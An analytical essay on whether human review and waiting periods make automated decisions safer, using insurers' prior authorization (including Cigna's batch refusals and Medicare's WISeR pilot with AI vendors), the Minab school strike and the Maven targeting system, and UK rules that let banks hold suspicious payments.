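Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, have better evidence on who gets screened out, but only for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) drugs. They studied Pennsylvania Medicaid plans that required prior authorization only for patients on one side of an age cutoff, such as 18. Comparing patients just above and below the cutoff, they found that the requirement reduced use by 14.7%. Patients who did get their drug waited 2.4 days longer on average.

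An ADHD diagnosis was the main condition for approval. Use fell by 24.2% among patients without a diagnosis, but it also fell by 17.6% among patients with one, who should have been able to get approval. Diagnosed patients accounted for about 81% of the total reduction, and Alpert and Sun conclude that the inconvenience of applying reduced use more than the criteria did.

By the study's own figures, about 85% of the people taking these drugs had a diagnosis, so a plan that turned patients away at random would have produced almost the same result as the 81%, at least by this measure. The measure is rough because Alpert and Sun had to predict some of the diagnoses from other records, and one plan also required patients to have tried its preferred drugs first. Brot and colleagues found slightly more encouraging signs in Medicare, where restrictions had less effect on classes of drugs with large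 expected benefits. Still, insurers' screening for ADHD drugs seems closer to random, and prior authorization that screens at random may well do more harm than good.

Doctors report much worse effects. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,000 doctors in December 2025, according to *Denials, delays and burdens keep growing* in Becker's ASC Review. Of those doctors, 95% said prior authorization delays necessary care, 79% said patients abandon treatment because of it, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event such as a hospital stay or a death. These are percentages of doctors rather than patients, so a doctor who has seen one such event in a career counts the same as one who sees them every month. The AMA also campaigns against prior authorization. But the two economic studies would lead us to expect delays and abandoned treatment too.

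Appeals are harder to interpret. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals in 2024, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all refusals. As with the aged care reviews, the appealed cases are probably not typical. KFF also points out that the first request may have lacked a document, in which case the refusal was correct on the evidence the insurer had. Either way, the patient waited for treatment that the insurer eventually agreed to cover, at least in part.

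### A signature in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, signed refusals of claims. Patients had already received the tests and treatments, so this wasn't prior authorization, but the sign-off worked in a similar way. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

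Cigna kept a list of the procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. Software compared each claim with the list and sent the mismatches to a doctor, who refused them in batches with an electronic signature. A former Cigna doctor said refusing 50 claims took ten seconds. Internal records showed that over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, including 121,000 by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

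Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was incorrect to say doctors could reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. Former Cigna doctors confirmed that they used the system to refuse claims quickly.

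If the records are right, the doctors reviewed these claims in name only. A reviewer can change a decision only with the relevant information, enough time to use it and the freedom to disagree. Cigna's doctors were apparently free to disagree, but they had neither the file nor enough time. Reviewing 300,000 claims at ten minutes each would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for those two months.

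The list may have been right about most of these claims, but nobody outside Cigna knows how often it was wrong. In one mistaken refusal, Cigna would not pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed Nick van Terheyden, a physician, lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal such refusals.

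The cost of the old reviews had also limited how many claims Cigna refused. A refusal that went through a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim, which is less than a proper review would have cost. As with Robodebt, cheaper processing made it profitable to pursue people the organisation had previously left alone. On paper, the doctor had the same place in the process before and after the change.

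### What the signature is still good for

Requiring a human decision can make a bad system more acceptable. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that people can't do this reliably. The requirement then reassures the public and lets an agency adopt a tool it might otherwise have had to justify, and the person overseeing the tool is blamed when it fails.

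Green wants an agency to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable, give evidence that any proposed human oversight works, and get approval after public review before using the algorithm, rather than simply remove the human. This puts the effort at the stage where a decision can still affect thousands of cases. It also relies on the public reviewers having the time and knowledge that the person at the screen lacked, which Green's own argument gives some reason to doubt.

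The usual reply is that a signature at least makes someone responsible, and this is partly right. Van Terheyden's letter carried a doctor's name, and reporters could later find out how many other claims she had refused. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have trouble meeting their legal duties. A doctor who could lose her licence for signing without reading the file has a reason to read it or refuse to sign.

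But a former executive and his team, not the doctor, wrote Cigna's list, and another former official said the legal department had approved the idea. A doctor who insisted on ten minutes per file would have fallen far behind on the monthly scorecard that tracked how many cases each doctor handled. Responsibility improves decisions only if it falls on somebody who could have decided otherwise, so it would have been more useful to have an executive sign off on the list, with the evidence for it attached.

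### Medicare hires AI companies

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had long required prior authorization for only a few services. Requiring it for regular non-emergency ambulance trips saved about $650 million over four years. In January 2026 the agency in charge, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Private vendors use AI to help review requests for 13 services that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds.

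CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal. Vendors receive a share of the savings from refusals that stand, and CMS reduces the payment if their decisions are inaccurate or late. The share is up to 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group whose lawsuit is described in Crowell & Moring's *WISeR Under Scrutiny*. A vendor could therefore earn up to $200 for refusing a $1,000 injection, but would earn nothing for approving it. *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that opposes the pilot, reports that CMS's own actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

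CMS has tried to counter this by letting doctors resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician. A vendor also loses its payment if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. But appeals are not much of a threat, because a doctor can appeal only after performing the procedure and billing for it, which means risking the whole fee (DLA Piper, 2026).

Use of these services has fallen. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that Neprash and Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Neprash said they can't yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. A rushed launch may also explain some of the fall. According to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid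 public backlash*, within three months CMS had questioned the performance of at least four of the six vendors or asked them for corrective plans.

EFF sued to get CMS's records, and about 1,800 pages have been released. They show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved, according to EFF. High refusal rates don't prove the vendors are wrong, because CMS picked services it already suspected. Under its older prior authorization programmes, CMS refused 22.9% of requests in 2024.

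Individual errors are better evidence of how well clinicians review refusals. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, a radiologist describes recording four times that a patient had no numbness, then receiving a refusal that cited numbness. Another doctor requested a neck injection and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect the AI caused these errors, while the head of one vendor says he hasn't heard of such errors. A clinician who had read the file should have noticed them, whatever the cause.

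In June a House committee voted to cut off the pilot's funding, but Senate Republicans blocked an attempt over the summer to end the pilot. CMS plans to add more services to it and to exempt doctors who have a good record of following the rules.

Courts have settled little about AI refusals so far. EFF's suit was about records, not the pilot itself. Mondaq's *Medicare's New AI Payment Review Model* describes a case against a Medicare Advantage insurer in which the plaintiffs alleged that more than 90% of an automated tool's refusals were reversed on appeal. About 81% of all appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage are reversed, so the alleged rate is weaker evidence against the tool than it seems.

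### Machines may approve, people must refuse

Under CMS's rule, software may approve a request but only a person may refuse one. In a 2025 survey by state insurance regulators, 84% of insurers said they use AI tools, and insurers have consistently said they don't use AI to refuse requests. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* describes a growing body of state legislation that presses insurers to show that AI doesn't replace human judgment. Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox*, a software vendor's blog post, lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as states where AI alone can't refuse a request on medical grounds. A law that requires only a doctor's decision wouldn't necessarily have stopped Cigna's refusals, which all carried a doctor's signature.

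Whether the rule makes sense depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose a clinician's review costs $100 and always gives the right answer, and the software can estimate the chance that a request is valid. Approving or refusing without review is then cheaper than reviewing if the chance that the decision is wrong, multiplied by the cost of that mistake, is below $100. The costs in this table are invented.

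| | Cost of a wrong approval | Cost of a wrong refusal | Approve without review if chance of validity is above | Refuse without review if it is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection for severe pain | $1,000 | $5,000 | 90% | 2% |
| Blood test already done | $350 | $350 | 71% | 29% |
| Addictive drug | $20,000 | $5,000 | 99.5% | 2% |

For the injection, the asymmetric rule, which restricts only refusals, is close to ideal. Software can approve the clear cases, and almost no request is weak enough to refuse without review. For the blood test, the arithmetic would justify some automatic refusals, though $350 usually matters more to a patient than to an insurer. For the addictive drug, software should approve almost nothing by itself, so the rule guards against wrongful refusals when wrongful approvals are the greater concern.

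All of this assumes that the clinician reviews the request. If she signs a refusal for every request the software hasn't approved, the insurer is paying her but still refusing those requests automatically. A real review also makes refusing more expensive than approving, which discourages insurers from refusing small claims in bulk. WISeR weakens this deterrent by paying vendors for refusals.

The rule also doesn't cover most of the patients who go without the drug. In the example based on Brot and colleagues' figures, 24 of those 27 patients had never received a refusal, so no clinician would have seen their cases. Faster automatic approvals might help more of the 27 than careful review of refusals would, if someone still submits the request.

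AI can do that too, by drafting the form from the patient's record. For the ADHD drugs, this would mostly help patients who qualify, because the inconvenience had been keeping them away. Insurers would lose some of their savings and might respond with stricter criteria. Easier appeals could matter even more, because refusals are much less profitable if half of patients contest them instead of one in nine. Insurers are also preparing to automate. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report* describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries for software that would write requests, decide them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals, though a filing doesn't show that anyone uses the software.

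Software that writes requests also makes automatic approval riskier. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% in two years, and its inspector general suspects fraud. A dishonest clinic could learn which answers the insurer's software accepts and generate requests that contain them. Under the asymmetric rule, no clinician has to look at those requests, so the insurer would need people to check a random sample of approvals against patients' records.

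## Military targeting: the checks before the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. The target's file described a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, though the building had been a school for years. A Cigna doctor could have caught a wrong refusal by opening the patient's file, but opening this file would probably have revealed nothing odd.

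### From proposing a target to striking it

"Kill chain" is the military's term for the steps between noticing something and destroying it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* lists the US Air Force's six stages as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. If a drone films a missile launcher on a road, for example, analysts find the launcher in the footage, fix its position and track it as it moves. Staff then choose a weapon and get approval to use it, a crew fires, and somebody assesses what the weapon hit.

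Most of the work of targeting a building can happen long before a war, because the building doesn't move. Intelligence analysts record what the building is and who uses it, and imagery specialists study satellite pictures of it. Targeteers work out what a strike would achieve and which weapon to use. Lawyers consider whether the attack would be lawful, a commander approves it, and a launch crew carries it out. The crew can refuse an order it knows to be unlawful, but a crew given only coordinates and the words "naval facility" has no reason to refuse.

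Before a strike, staff also estimate the risk to civilians. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how a US-led team did this during the invasion of Iraq. The team estimated how likely a strike was to hurt civilians or damage their property, then looked for ways to reduce the risk, such as using a different weapon.

These people have different jobs but share much of their information. The official source on fixed sites is MIDB, a database from the 1980s that often relies on people entering updates by hand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, MIDB holds both the military's target lists and its no-strike lists. A reviewer who checks a proposed target against the no-strike list is therefore consulting the database that the target came from. If MIDB describes a school as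 a barracks, that error has probably also kept the school off the no-strike list.

A commander can also order target vetting, in which officials reconsider the intelligence behind a target, look at any new imagery and discuss disagreements about what the site is. Vetting is an "optional process" under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, though a former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the war, vetted targets before attacking Iran. If the Minab building was among them, officials didn't correct its description during vetting.

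### What Maven changed

Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines more than 150 sources of data and sits between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain* (2026), an essay based on public demonstrations and documents, describes how Maven works. Operators used to copy information by hand between eight or nine systems. In Maven, each target moves from column to column on the screen, like a task in project-management software. An operator turns a point on a map into a formal detection with three clicks, and the software then ranks the weapons that could strike it.

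About 2,000 people handled targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In army exercises, 20 soldiers using Maven handled the same volume. By 2024 the army's goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, which gives each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision. At that pace a review could easily become a formality, as at Cigna, unless somebody has already examined the target. Dropping the copying between nine systems saves time and avoids mistakes, but a person who assembles a file by hand also has to read it.

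In early news coverage, journalists asked whether Anthropic's AI model Claude had chosen the school. According to the essay, this was the wrong question, because the parts of Maven that detect targets are image-recognition and data-fusion programs, which are older than language models. Palantir added language models to Maven in late 2024 to summarise documents and answer questions.

### What the inquiry reportedly found

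The Pentagon began its full investigation in March 2026 and hasn't published the results. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose reports the Los Angeles Times republished. The officials described a series of missed opportunities rather than a single catastrophic decision.

The first opportunities came years before the war. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and new entrances separated the school from the military base next to it. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings on the ground. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that wasn't connected to MIDB, and commanders never received the information. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, as the Los Angeles Times also reports, but nobody updated the database.

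In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. By comparison, the UK Ministry of Defence (2003) described a list of just over 900 potential targets for the coalition's campaign against Saddam Hussein's government and forces. In earlier conflicts staff had spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of that work in minutes. The Minab building went into the system with its old description and became a recommended target for the first day.

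Some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and it isn't clear why. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. The software may well have done everything Palantir promised and still made its users less careful. If they had known that nothing was checking the age of the data, some might have checked it themselves.

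Central Command also skipped a review that had become routine, though it was never mandatory. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians by mistake, and the Pentagon then built up teams to prevent such harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of targets, assessed whether civilians were likely to be there, and developed less risky ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90%. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and planners didn't involve it, so it didn't review the Minab site.

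*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials thought the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. The officials who described the inquiry said it was unclear whether the missing review would have raised questions about the Minab site. Both groups may be right, since a programme can prevent many deaths and still miss a particular error.

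Some of the facts are still disputed. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators gave a reported toll of at least 175 people, including about 120 children, which is higher than the latest figure of more than 150. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, called the investigation "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). That fits poorly with satellite images showing a walled-off site, though a wall would not stop neighbouring buildings from being targets. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

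People outside the government may not be able to check these accounts for some time. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon still hadn't released it in early December. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, in which case the 30 days wouldn't have started.

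### The case for meetings and disagreement

Artificial Bureaucracy argues that the most important loss was the time people used to spend disagreeing about targets. No set of rules fits every case, so any organisation that runs on rules needs people who notice exceptions. A form may have a box for the type of facility, but probably not one for whether that type is still correct. Somebody in a meeting might ask about that, even if the meeting was called only to go through the list.

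On this view, an organisation can't admit how much it depends on such people, because its authority comes from appearing to follow rules. If it conceded that results depend on which people are involved, its procedures would look optional. People therefore use their judgment while appearing only to follow the procedure. A reformer who studies the written process sees meetings, reports and presentations with no obvious product, and removes them. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has praised swarms of bees for passing on information without weekly reports or meetings to prepare for other meetings. But the essay argues that Maven kept the bureaucracy's rules and removed the discretion that had made them workable.

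If this is right, an organisation may leave some functions unrecorded because it has an interest in doing so, which is worse than leaving them out because nobody needed to write them down. A manager who is asked what a meeting is for will give its stated purpose.

The essay also draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who used "friction" to mean the uncertainty, error and contradiction that keep military operations from going to plan. This differs from the friction of forms and queues because an army can't abolish false intelligence reports the way it can abolish a meeting. The essay connects the two by arguing that commanders learn to judge contradictory reports by spending time on them, so with less time they face the same contradictions but notice fewer of them.

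This account of how judgment disappears is plausible, but it doesn't fit all the facts about Minab. The essay appeared in March, before the reports about the inquiry. Those reports support its claim that planners hurried and relied on Maven. But they also show that people had reviewed the building several times since 2019, years before the rush, and that these slower reviews didn't correct the mistaken entry either.

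One of the essay's historical examples has a similar weakness. Marc Garlasco, who ran the Pentagon's targeting of Iraqi leaders in 2003, recommended 50 strikes, and none killed its intended target. The essay attributes this to a process that moved too fast for anyone to discover that the strikes were hitting the wrong places. But leaders in hiding move around, so a slower process might just as easily have hit places they had already left. The intelligence was bad, and more time would have helped only if someone had used it to get better intelligence.

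### The British-led shifts of 2003

The essay's best evidence for caution comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of urgent targets in the same war. Fyfe had been a duty officer in the coalition's air operations centre, where officers of Britain's Royal Air Force held some of the leading positions and worked under stricter rules about when to attack. American shift leaders tended to press ahead, while British ones reviewed the risks and benefits again before approving a strike. Fyfe wrote that the British leaders' "more reserved, conservative personalities" had a "very positive dampening effect" on a sometimes chaotic pace. The British-led shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant harm to civilians or their property.

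Fyfe saw this work first-hand, and the British officers did stop operations from going ahead too soon many times. But there is little evidence for comparing accident rates under British and American leaders, because the invasion lasted only weeks, with few shifts, and friendly fire is rare. Suppose the campaign had produced four serious incidents and British officers had led a quarter of the shifts. Even if who was in charge made no difference, there would be a 32% chance that all four incidents happened under American leaders.

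Nobody assigned the officers to shifts at random, either, so the British may have been in charge at quieter times. Slower shifts presumably also approved fewer strikes, which would reduce accidents without making any strike safer. A fair comparison would count incidents per strike, targets that escaped, and soldiers who waited longer for help.

The stricter rules are the biggest complication, because a rule that forbids the riskiest strikes will reduce accidents even when an impatient officer applies it. An air force that wanted the British results would need to know whether they came from the rules or from the officers' temperament, because the rules would be much easier to copy.

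### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

In 1999, long before Maven, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake during its air war over Kosovo. The essay takes this account from a book by Jon Lindsay, a US Navy intelligence officer in that war. The CIA had proposed striking a Yugoslav government supply office. Its analysts had the street address but no coordinates, so they estimated the position from three outdated maps. They chose a building 440 metres from the right one, and the Chinese embassy had recently moved into it.

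The State Department knew about the move, but the military's database of facilities still had the old location. Officials reviewed the target several times and missed the error, because each review relied on the one before. Lindsay calls this circular reporting. The growing file of supporting documents "created the illusion of multiple validations", although all the documents traced back to the same error.

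On the night of the strike, an intelligence analyst phoned headquarters to express doubts. When headquarters asked specifically about harm to civilians nearby, the analyst couldn't name a concern. The strike went ahead and killed three Chinese journalists.

The Belgrade bombing is evidence that time and disagreement are not enough. The process was much slower than Maven's, several people had checked the target, and someone who doubted it reached headquarters by phone before the bombs fell. However, there was pressure to produce targets in 1999 too, because General Wesley Clark had demanded 2,000 of them. The phone call also supports part of the essay's argument, because headquarters asked about a standard category of risk and did not act on a doubt that fell outside it.

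### Why commanders want speed

The US Air Force began to shorten the kill chain because its targets were learning to hide. Serbian tanks sat under trees when they weren't fighting, and the Taliban hid in caves. If a launcher is visible for only ten minutes, a committee can't meet in time to approve a strike on it.

Speed can also save the lives of a military's own soldiers. The U.S. Air Force's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility* describes a B-1 bomber crew that was ready to fly home during the 2003 invasion of Iraq when Iraqi Republican Guard troops attacked American soldiers. The soldiers radioed for help, and the crew turned back, coordinated with the soldiers and the targeting team, and hit the Iraqi positions. Each extra approval would have left the soldiers under fire for longer.

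A report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, considers the same problem in a larger war. As the UK Defence Journal summarises it, ministers and senior officials who once helped plan individual strikes over weeks couldn't do so in a war with hundreds of strikes a day. Mid-level or even junior commanders would have to decide. Some of the practitioners the think tank interviewed doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical checks, because Britain's enemies don't feel bound by them and delay is itself dangerous.

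The team building Britain's new targeting network holds that legal and ethical safeguards must speed up operations, not constrain them. According to the think tank's report, this is a misunderstanding, because safeguards are extra steps and even automated ones add time.

That is true of a check made between spotting a target and striking it. But the Minab building stood in the same place for years with a football pitch beside it, and analysts could have corrected its entry at any time without delaying any strike. The arguments about hidden tanks and soldiers under fire don't apply to a building like this. The planners did have a reason to strike many places at once, before Iran could respond, but for that they needed many ready targets, not a quick decision about each.

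Keeping such a list up to date takes a lot of work. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the intelligence agencies set out to update several thousand old targets there, and the critical ones took more than a year. In Syria, some of the targeting data was 10 or 20 years old. Checking only for obvious mistakes takes much less time. If comparing a fixed target with a recent image and a public map takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets take about 167 hours, which is about four weeks of work for one person or just over two working days for ten people.

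### Why more reviews may not help

In this invented example, ten of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Five are slips made in preparing the list, such as mistyped coordinates, and five come from outdated database entries. A reviewer who compares each target with the database catches 60% of the slips but none of the outdated entries, because those targets match the database. A reviewer who looks up each place on a recent public map catches 60% of both kinds of error. The example assumes that one reviewer's chance of catching a slip doesn't depend on what the others caught.

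| Checks | Slips left | Outdated entries left | Wrong targets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| One database review | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Two database reviews | 0.8 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Five database reviews | 0.05 | 5 | 5.05 |
| One database review and one map check | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 |

At least five wrong targets remain however many times the database is reviewed. One database review plus a map check half as good, catching 30% of each kind of error, would leave 4.9, which is slightly better than five database reviews.

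The extra approvals also create false confidence. A commander who believed that five reviewers had each independently caught 60% of all errors would expect about one wrong target in 10,000, but the real figure in this example is one in 200. Unlike Pennarun's software inspectors, who failed together because they relaxed, these five reviewers can fail together even if they are all conscientious, because they are reading the same entry.

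Checks can also be independent in their reasoning. The British shift leaders had different rules and habits, so they could stop a strike that their American colleagues would have approved on the same facts. They might still have approved the Minab strike if their information had come from the same database. The civilian-harm team had a better chance of catching the error because it started by asking who was near the target, which might have led it to a map or a business listing. The school appeared in both, according to the essay. But if the team had started with the no-strike list, it would probably have repeated the error.

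Independent information helps only if someone can use it to stop an operation. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail to detect supply trucks, and sent aircraft wherever computers predicted a convoy would be. The sensors couldn't tell a truck from an ox cart. The CIA reported that the Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more trucks in a single year than were thought to exist in all of North Vietnam. The CIA's comparison was an excellent check, but according to the essay, nobody outside the programme had the standing to challenge its results.

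Before the strikes in both Belgrade and Minab, somebody in the American government had the right information. The State Department knew where the embassy was, and an analyst had recorded what had changed at the school. A simple remedy would be to suspend a target automatically whenever an analyst records that the site may have changed, and to keep it suspended until a named person has resolved the question. This would delay a few valid strikes, but it would also let an analyst stop a mistaken one by recording the change.

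### The check that Palantir added

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target. It looks for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. Central Command's staff had expected something like this from Maven before the war.

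How much an automated check helps depends on which sources it reads. If it compares a target only with MIDB, it will identify the Minab building as a naval facility, as five human reviewers would. If it also reads the separate tools where analysts leave remarks, it could find the 2019 note. At least two of those tools have historically had no link to the official database, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the problem continues. Some targeting experts hope for automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps, and in June the Pentagon introduced a similar project that uses AI agents.

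Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy who knew that American software used them could label a missile store as a school. It therefore makes sense for the software to flag a conflict and leave the decision to a person, as those experts propose. That person needs time to investigate. If the software flags 50 targets on the eve of an attack, a civilian-harm team of one could investigate only a few of them in time.

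The Pentagon could replace "some anomalies" with an estimated catch rate by running the function on old entries for sites whose present use it has confirmed by other means. The test should include Minab, but passing that case alone would prove little, because Palantir built the function after the strike. Central Command's staff could also use the result to judge how far they can rely on Maven to find stale data. In February, they were already relying on it for this without knowing whether it could do it.

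## Waiting time: payment holds, cooling-off periods and enforced pauses

More time before the Minab strike would have helped only if somebody had used it to check the database entry. Other delays can be useful even if nobody reviews anything during them. Some email programs hold each message for a few seconds after the sender presses "send", so a sender who notices a missing attachment in that time can take the message back.

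A delay like this can help in three ways. New information may arrive, as when the supervisor in the pump example finds out during the wait that the old pump is repairable. A temporary state of mind may pass, such as anger, or panic caused by a fraudster. And an action that will be hard to undo stays easy to cancel for longer. This last benefit depends on one of the others, because someone who has learned nothing and feels the same as before has no reason to cancel.

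### How a bank transfer scam works

Before Britain introduced its Faster Payments system in 2008, an ordinary electronic transfer took about three working days. Faster Payments moves the money almost instantly, which is very convenient, but it also removed the days in which a customer might have mentioned the payment to a relative, had second thoughts and phoned the bank.

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks people into sending money. For example, a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud team warns a customer that thieves are emptying her account and tells her to move her savings to a "safe" account at once. The bank's identity checks don't help, because the real customer is making the payment. The criminals quickly move the money on. Banks recovered only 16% of the value of victims' eligible claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP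 Scam Policies* (2026), a study for Britain's payments regulator.

Other scams work more slowly. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, gives figures for 2025 in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Purchase scams, in which a buyer pays for goods that never arrive, made up 71% of cases and cost £671 on average. Fake investments accounted for 38% of losses, at about £14,900 per case. Victims of romance scams, who believe they are in a relationship with the criminal, made 9.7 payments on average.

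### The 2024 rule on holding payments

Until October 2024, British banks had to deliver or refuse most payments by the end of the next business day. They may now hold a suspicious transfer within the UK until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order.

Under HM Treasury's draft of the rule, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a bank may delay a payment only if, by the end of the next business day, it has established reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The delay must be for contacting the payer or a relevant third party, and may last no longer than that takes. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* mentions the police and other banks as possible third parties. The bank must also tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it and what they need to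 do.

According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), suspicion must have an objective basis in fact. An unusual payment justifies only a first inquiry. The bank must cover any interest or charges the delay causes the customer, but not losses such as missed investment profits.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) states that payment delays are meant to give banks time to "break the spell" of the fraudster. Persuading the customer matters because someone who still trusts the fraudster can get around a refusal by sending the money through another bank.

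If nobody from the bank called, the effect of the wait would depend on how soon victims realised the truth by themselves. Suppose half of the customers who are still deceived realise it in each period of length h. The share who realise during a delay of length t is then 1 − 2^(−t/h). The values of h in this table are invented.

| Scam | h | Realise within one day | Realise within four days |
|---|---|---|---|
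| Caller posing as the bank | 6 hours | 94% | almost 100% |
| Fee to release a fake lottery prize | 2 days | 29% | 75% |
| Fake investment | 1 year | 0.2% | 0.8% |

A one-year hold may be about right for fake investments, since Frontier Economics cites evidence that victims take up to 18 months on average to report them. With a four-day hold, the criminals would still get nearly all of that money, only four days later. It also wouldn't expose most purchase scams, because the buyer doesn't expect the goods until the seller has the money. A call from the bank can still help in both cases by telling the customer something she didn't know.

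### Fraud before and after

UK Finance reports APP losses of £459.7 million in 2023, £484.0 million in 2024 and £576.4 million in 2025. Losses rose by 19% in 2025, the first full year of the new rule. But Frontier Economics found that losses over Faster Payments were about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year.

The two disagree mainly because they date the scams differently. UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it, so its 2025 total includes many scams from before the rule. Frontier counts each scam by the date of the payment, and includes only those that victims reported within six months. UK Finance objects that the six-month limit leaves out many romance and investment scams, which victims are slow to notice. Frontier applied the same limit to both periods, so the comparison is fair unless such scams became more common, and UK Finance's figures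 suggest they did. The 21% fall is therefore good evidence about scams that victims notice quickly, but not about the rest.

Neither set of figures shows what payment holds achieved. Three weeks before the hold rule took effect, another rule began requiring banks to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 each, which gave them a strong reason to prevent fraud. In a set of slides, *Independent evaluation of the PSR's APP scam policies* (2026), Frontier Economics says it thinks this was a key cause of the fall, partly because fraud fell most at the firms with the worst records, which had the most to lose. However, unusually bad records also tend to improve without any new policy. The slides list the law on delayed payments as outside the study's scope. Some fraud may also have moved to personal payments abroad, where annual losses rose from £21 million to £60 million between 2023 and 2025.

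In June 2026 a member of parliament asked how often banks had used the new power in 2025 and how much fraud it had stopped. The Treasury minister, Rachel Blake, answered in *Payments* (2026) that the Treasury doesn't collect this data. Before the rule took effect, the Regulatory Policy Committee had rated the plan for monitoring it as weak in an official review of the government's cost estimates, *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

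### What holds cost honest payers

Banks told Frontier Economics that they now question customers more and hold more payments, mostly risky ones such as transfers to cryptocurrency exchanges. They didn't provide comparable figures on how many legitimate payments they had delayed. One firm worried about business customers, whose held payments might be wages or part of a property purchase. The ombudsman for bank complaints reported relatively few about delays, and the number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in a year. This suggests that holds haven't put many people off using the system, but growth in payments could miss serious harm to individual customers, since someone whose house purchase fell through because of a hold would still need a bank account.

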